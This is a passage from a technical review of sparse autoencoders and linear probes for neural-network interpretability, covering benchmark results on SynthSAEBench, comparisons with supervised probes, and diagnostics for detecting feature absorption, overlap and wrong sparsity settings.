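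The third row is probably the most important. In the small hierarchy, features with the same parent could overlap by 0.3 or more, but no two of them appeared in the same activation, so every projection onto an active feature was exact. In SynthSAEBench, 33 other active features interfere with each projection. If all have equal strength and the overlaps are random, the interference is typically about a fifth of the feature's own strength. Matching pursuit subtracts these inexact projections, and the errors become part of the residual that later steps fit.

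The missing latents add to the problem. After the encoder subtracts the features it can represent, the residual still contains the features that have no latent, and the encoder must continue for a fixed number of steps. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so the contribution of each is unknown. Adding features to the small hierarchy until they outnumber the dimensions, while keeping a latent for each feature, would test overlap separately from missing latents.

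Both findings can therefore be correct. Language models probably resemble SynthSAEBench more closely, since they represent more features than they have dimensions and many features are active at once. Co-occurring words also overlapped heavily in the word autoencoders, the case matching pursuit handles worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that matching pursuit autoencoders trained on a language model also reconstructed well but scored poorly on other tests.

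### Comparison with supervised probes

On SynthSAEBench, no autoencoder design matched probes trained with labels. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best nested autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relate this result to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that sparse autoencoders also do worse than logistic probes on language models.

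The gap on the benchmark comes partly from scoring. The researchers used labelled data to choose the best threshold for each probe, but counted a latent as firing whenever its value was above zero. Tuning the latent's threshold could remove many weak false positives, but it could not recover occurrences where an absorbed latent does not fire. The probes were also trained on about 1.6 million labelled activations, far more than most researchers can collect for a concept in a language model.

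Xiao and Wilson made a comparison with fewer labels on three small language models. They used 600 labelled texts to choose the latent that best detected each emotion, news topic or film-review sentiment, then tested it on 1,200 other texts. They did the same with the activations' coordinates along the readout's own axes, without using an autoencoder. In all 18 settings, the best single coordinate had a higher AUROC than the average for latents chosen from autoencoders trained on those coordinates, by up to 0.18. Some of the differences were negligible, and the settings shared models and datasets. But the result suggests that a latent can detect a concept well simply because the activations already make it easy to find.

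Labelling is worthwhile when a researcher knows which concept to detect and needs to detect it reliably. An autoencoder saves less labelling than it seems to, because the researcher still needs labels to choose a latent and measure how often it fails. If a latent finds 88% of a concept's occurrences, measuring that rate to within four percentage points takes about 250 labelled occurrences. The same labels could train a simple probe for comparison, as long as the researcher keeps separate examples for testing.

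Finding a concept's direction requires more labels than detecting the concept, because the researcher also has to label the correlated features or collect pairs of examples that differ only in the concept. The extra work is worthwhile for a few concepts with known correlates, but not for thousands.

An autoencoder is more useful when the researcher does not yet know which concepts to look for. It can suggest concepts and help find examples of rare ones. If a concept occurs in one text in a thousand, finding 250 examples by random sampling means reading about 250,000 texts. With a latent that fires mostly on the concept, the researcher can find them quickly by reading the texts on which it fires. The researcher should also label some texts on which the latent does not fire, since these include the examples it misses because of absorption.

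## Which diagnostics detect the distortion

Nobody knows the true feature directions of a language model, so researchers cannot compare a latent or a probe with them. They rely on indirect checks, such as reconstruction error or agreement between training runs. Each check detects some distortions and misses others, and several give good scores even when an autoencoder has merged correlated features.

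### Reconstruction

Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. A low value shows that the autoencoder fails to capture part of the activations, but its latents may not match the network's features even when the value is high.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how well autoencoders reconstructed artificial activations and recovered the features in them. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation combined about 20 of them. The autoencoders matched the data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested autoencoders all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of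 them among the most common.

Explained variance can be this high partly because common features contribute most of the variance. In this test, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all occurrences. Latents can also rebuild an activation without matching any feature. Of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a given activation accounts for about 12% of its squared length, and the autoencoder can use 20 latents to rebuild it. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in that test, so it was possible to recover them.

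The features in these tests fired independently, so correlated firing did not cause the failures. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. But their test is already hard for another reason, because 20 random directions in 100 dimensions interfere strongly. Projecting onto one active feature picks up interference nearly half as strong as the feature itself, compared with about a fifth in SynthSAEBench.

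In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, which includes correlated features and hierarchies. The recovery score is the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents.

| Design | Variance explained, L0 20 | Recovery, L0 20 | Variance explained, L0 100 | Recovery, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
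| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Nested | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU again explained most of the variance but recovered the features poorly. This result does not isolate the effect of correlation, because SynthSAEBench also differs from the first test in its overlaps, hierarchy and number of features. The nested design came last here but had the best recovery in the benchmark's original study. The two studies used different scores and training settings, and neither L0 in the table matches the benchmark's average of 34 active features.

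### Random baselines

An autoencoder with random components should score poorly on a test that measures whether features are correct. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such autoencoders as baselines on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second did the same with its encoder directions. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

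The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use only the best one or five latents, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latent values for one word with those for another. For instance, replacing values for "Paris" with values for "Tokyo" should change the country the model names but not the language.

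| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The baselines came close, but no single one matched the trained autoencoder on every test. Across both models and all layers, trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of one-latent probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. In a separate test, a language model predicted which texts would activate a latent, based on the latent's description. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained BatchTopK autoencoder and 88% of the time for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization.

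That baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature orthogonal to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the maximum similarity to such a feature to 0.31. This change reduced the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. The random decoder in the table also contained some information about the data, because its directions were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

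A random baseline can show that a test is too easy, but not that a trained autoencoder has separated correlated features, because a latent that merges them can also beat a random one. Steering selectivity tests separation more directly by comparing a latent's intended effect with its side effects, but it requires labels for the other concepts.

### When a small error implies correct latent values

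Even with the correct dictionary, a small reconstruction error can hide large errors in the latent values if directions overlap. Let h be the difference between the latent values and the true coefficients, with s non-zero entries. If no two of the directions involved overlap by more than μ in absolute value, the resulting reconstruction error satisfies

‖Dh‖² ≥ (1 − (s − 1)μ) ‖h‖²

This follows from expanding the square. The diagonal terms add up to ‖h‖², and the overlap terms can cancel at most (s − 1)μ times that amount. If the factor in brackets is positive, the error in the latent values is at most

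‖h‖ ≤ ‖Dh‖ / √(1 − (s − 1)μ)

For two orthogonal latents, a reconstruction error of 0.1 means the error in the latent values is also 0.1. If their overlap is 0.9, the latent error can be 0.32, with one value about 0.22 too high and the other 0.22 too low. For s latents with pairwise overlaps of at most μ, the bound on latent error gives no guarantee once (s − 1)μ reaches 1, which happens at eight latents if μ is 0.15.

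Researchers can get a sharper result by replacing the factor in brackets with the smallest eigenvalue of the table of overlaps between latents that are active together. A value near zero shows that different combinations of these latents give almost the same activation. The calculation needs no labels, but it assumes that the dictionary is correct. Suppose that the true directions d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal and the autoencoder has learned latents along d₁ and d₁ + d₂. Both dictionaries can rebuild every activation in the plane if negative values are allowed, and the smallest eigenvalue for the learned dictionary is 0.29. This value correctly indicates that the latent values are well determined, but it doesn't show that the second latent is a mixture.

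### Agreement between training runs

If two autoencoders start from different random values but learn the same latents, the latents are less likely to be accidents of training. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure this agreement. For two dictionaries with n directions each, a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, their score is

agreement = (1/n) max over π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

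where π is a one-to-one pairing of the directions. This is an MCC that compares the learned directions of two runs with each other instead of with the true ones.

Song and colleagues tested agreement between runs on activations built from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three directions chosen independently for each activation. TopK autoencoders recovered the true directions with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard autoencoders. Agreement between runs ended at similar values, so it was a good substitute for recovery in this setting. The 0.63 is close to chance, since two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6. Chance agreement is much lower in a language model, which has far more dimensions, and there TopK autoencoders reached an agreement of about 0.80 between runs. Song and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Paulo and Belrose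 that standard autoencoders trained on the same data sometimes shared only about 30% of their latents.

The theory behind the score explains why agreement should imply recovery in some cases. If an autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly with k latents, and no two sets of k latents can produce the same activation, then sufficiently varied data determine the dictionary up to order and scale. Song and colleagues use a version of this theorem in which the number of suitable activations required is k times the square of the number of possible combinations of k latents. That is 940,800 even for their small test. They used 50,000, so recovery can succeed with less data than the theorem requires. But the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery in language models, because correlated features make combinations less varied and the autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly.

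When reconstruction is imperfect, different runs can converge to the same wrong dictionary. In the earlier example with one latent for punctuation and commas, the loss had a single minimum. If three quarters of punctuation marks are commas, that minimum is 40 degrees from the punctuation direction. Every successful run reaches it, so agreement between runs is 1, although the latent's similarity to the true direction is only 0.77. A low L0 can also cause this problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that training with a low L0 moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there, so adding more random starting points cannot reveal the mistake.

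Low agreement is also hard to interpret. If a network has more features than an autoencoder has latents, two runs may each correctly learn a different subset of the features. An average of 0.80 could mean either that every latent differs slightly or that a fifth of them are unrelated. The score compares only directions, and Nelson and colleagues found that runs with similar directions can still activate different latents.

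Changing the training data between runs makes the check more sensitive to co-firing. If the second dataset has the same features but commas make up a quarter of punctuation marks instead of three quarters, the single latent moves from 40 to 17 degrees and its similarity between runs falls from 1 to 0.92. A latent that follows only the punctuation feature would not move. A researcher should still compare this fall with the variation between runs on the same data.

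### Similarity between decoder directions

An autoencoder with the wrong L0 mixes the same common features into many latents, which makes their directions more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the h latents:

c_dec = (2 / (h(h − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. If two latents follow orthogonal features but also contain parts γᵢ and γⱼ of a third feature, their similarity is γᵢγⱼ instead of zero, whether the mixing is positive or negative.

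In the setting with 50 orthogonal features and a true L0 of 11, the average over five runs was lowest at an L0 of 11. JumpReLU autoencoders followed broadly the same pattern. Reducing the number of dimensions to 40 forced the features to overlap slightly, but the minimum was still close to 11. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, near the L0 at which the latents were cleanest.

The curves were less clear in language models. In Llama-3.2-1b, the average had a distinct minimum near an L0 of 200. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200 but was nearly flat above that, with its minimum in the flat part. Probing performance peaked at the bend near 200, not at the minimum. At layer 12, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using the measure to rule out an L0 that is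 clearly too low, preferably together with probing tests. They consider it most useful where no labelled tests exist, as with models trained on biological or chemical data.

The average absolute cosine similarity between latents can miss mixing that affects only some of them. This average is about 0.017 for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. If a tenth of the latents each contain 0.3 of the same extra feature, only 1% of pairs become noticeably more similar, and the average rises by about 4%. The average can also miss severe mixing if the latents remain orthogonal. For example, if the true directions are d₁ and d₂, latents along d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ have a similarity of zero, although both are 45 degrees from the true directions.

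The opposite error can occur when the true feature directions overlap. In the cat and happy example, the correct dictionary has a similarity of 0.6, and a wrong dictionary with orthogonal directions has a lower similarity. Networks can arrange co-occurring features in clusters of overlapping directions, so the L0 with the lowest average similarity may not give the most accurate latents. The test with 40 dimensions does not cover this case because it used only slight overlaps.

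The method also requires training a separate autoencoder for each L0 value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise the average. This worked very well on artificial data, but on language models it needed so much tuning that they consider it of limited use.

### Dorrell's test on new data

Dorrell's condition for an optimal dictionary can also serve as a diagnostic. For two latents A and B, 1 minus their overlap must lie within the range of values that B takes when A is off, measured relative to B's overall average.

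If the second latent has strength 1 in 5% of English activations, including some where the first latent is off, the range is 0 to 20 and the pair passes at any overlap. If in French text the second latent fires only when the first does, both ends of the range are zero, and the pair fails unless the two directions are identical. In Dorrell's tests, failures became more common as the new data became less similar to the training data.

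Failing the test means that training on the new data could lower the loss by changing the latents. Correct latents for punctuation and commas would fail, while absorbed ones can pass, so the test cannot show whether a dictionary is correct. It is good at detecting that features occur together differently in new data.

Sample size also affects the result because the condition depends on the largest value. If the second latent fires without the first in one of every 100,000 activations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Researchers should therefore compare datasets of equal size.

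### How reliable the standard benchmarks are

The tests in SAEBench are meant to show which autoencoders have better latents. Chanin audited six of these tests by repeating them on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracking their scores during training, and comparing the scores with true recovery on SynthSAEBench.

The next table combines two parts of the audit. The smallest reliable difference is how far apart two single-run scores must be to distinguish them with 95% confidence. The estimate comes from five repetitions on one Gemma-2-2b autoencoder. The correlations measure how closely a test's ranking of 35 artificial autoencoders matches their ranking by true score. The removal tests delete the latents most closely linked to a concept and measure the effect on probes.

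| Test | Typical score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with MCC | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.035 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Removing one class, 500 latents | 0.35 | 0.039 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 latents | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 500 latents | 0.35 | 0.086 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

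At the usual setting of 10 latents, scores on the test for removing one class had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). The test for removing a spurious correlation gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, although it looks reasonable at that setting. With 500 latents, scores on both tests fell as autoencoders trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either test. Their unreliability may explain why the two tests favoured different weights for balanced autoencoders.

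Probing was more reliable, especially in a newer version that used 113 datasets instead of 5. The newer version lowered the smallest reliable difference for one latent from 0.035 to 0.004. But probing stops distinguishing good autoencoders from better ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

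In the random-baseline comparison, the trained autoencoder scored 0.72 on one-latent probing and the random decoder scored 0.69. That gap is below the smallest reliable difference for a single run, and it was still not significant when Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. The test may have been too noisy to detect a real advantage.

Small design changes are even harder to evaluate. Chanin trained four versions of a nested autoencoder with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably separated the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other tests, a different version scored best with each seed. This part of the audit used a single language model, so the results may differ for others.

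### Checks for probes

The condition number of the activation covariance is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. In the example with ten noisy copies of one signal, the eigenvalues are 10.1 along the shared signal and 0.1 in the other nine directions, so the condition number is 101. A high condition number means that activations vary much less along some directions than others, which makes the weights of an unregularised probe unstable. A ridge penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue, so λ = 0.1 lowers the condition number to 51.

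The condition number is a poor indicator of whether a probe has the right direction. For the correlated, orthogonal French and accent features with noise variance 0.01, the eigenvalues in their plane are 0.41 and 0.11, a ratio of only 3.7, yet the difference in means is 31 degrees off. The condition number also depends on the scale of the coordinates, and with fewer texts than dimensions the smallest eigenvalue is always zero, whether or not the network is redundant. The variance inflation factor is more informative about correlation between labels.

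Refitting a probe on resampled texts shows how much its direction depends on the sample. The researcher draws many samples, fits a probe to each, and calculates the cosine similarities between the probes' weight vectors. Sampling whole documents is safer than sampling individual tokens, because tokens from the same document are not independent. Low similarity can mean that there is too little data, or that some components are redundant and the probe's weights are divided among them arbitrarily.

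Directions estimated from separate samples can be very similar and still be biased. With 4,000 dimensions and noise variance 0.01, difference-in-means directions from two sets of 10,000 texts would have a similarity of about 0.99. Both would still be about 31 degrees from the French direction, because the texts in both sets have the same correlation. Drawing the samples from different sources helps reveal the bias if the correlation varies between sources.

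Testing a probe where the correlate is absent reveals this bias directly. The researcher labels both concepts and examines all four combinations separately. For the difference in means, d₁ + 0.6d₂, the average scores are:

- 1.6 for French with accents;
- 1 for French without accents;
- 0.6 for other texts with accents;
- 0 for other texts without accents.

Accents raise the score by 0.6 whether or not the text is French, which exposes the bias. Accuracy is less sensitive to the bias because, with the threshold halfway between the class averages, the probe still classifies about 96% of the texts correctly in the two groups where accents are misleading. Researchers should therefore compare average scores as well as accuracy.

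This check does not detect a direction error caused by overlap. When the two features are independent and overlap by 0.5, the regression direction is 29 degrees off at the same noise level, but accents change its score only about 3% as much as French does. A researcher can detect this error by balancing the four groups and comparing the regression direction with the difference in means, which accents do not bias in balanced data. A large angle between the two directions indicates overlap or correlated noise. Neither check detects a correlated feature that nobody has labelled.

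### Choosing a check

The table lists the most useful check for each suspected problem. The hedging degree measures how existing latents change when a researcher adds new ones.

| Suspected problem | Check that can reveal it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Co-firing, in a probe | Average scores with and without the correlate, within each class | Labels for both concepts and examples of all four combinations |
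| Co-firing, in an autoencoder | Change in matched directions after training on different data | Two collections with the same features but different co-occurrence, and repeated runs on each |
| Overlap, in a probe | Angle between the regression direction and the difference in means | Labelled examples balanced across all four combinations |
| Overlap, in an autoencoder | Smallest eigenvalue of the overlaps between latents active together | Decoder directions and latent values, without labels |
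| Redundancy | Condition number and resampled weights, then removal of whole groups with refitting | Concept labels and more texts than dimensions |
| Too little width | Hedging degree | The autoencoder's training data and two further training runs, one with added latents |
| Wrong L0 | Average decoder similarity, with probing scores where possible | Autoencoders trained at many L0 values, and labels only for the probing scores |
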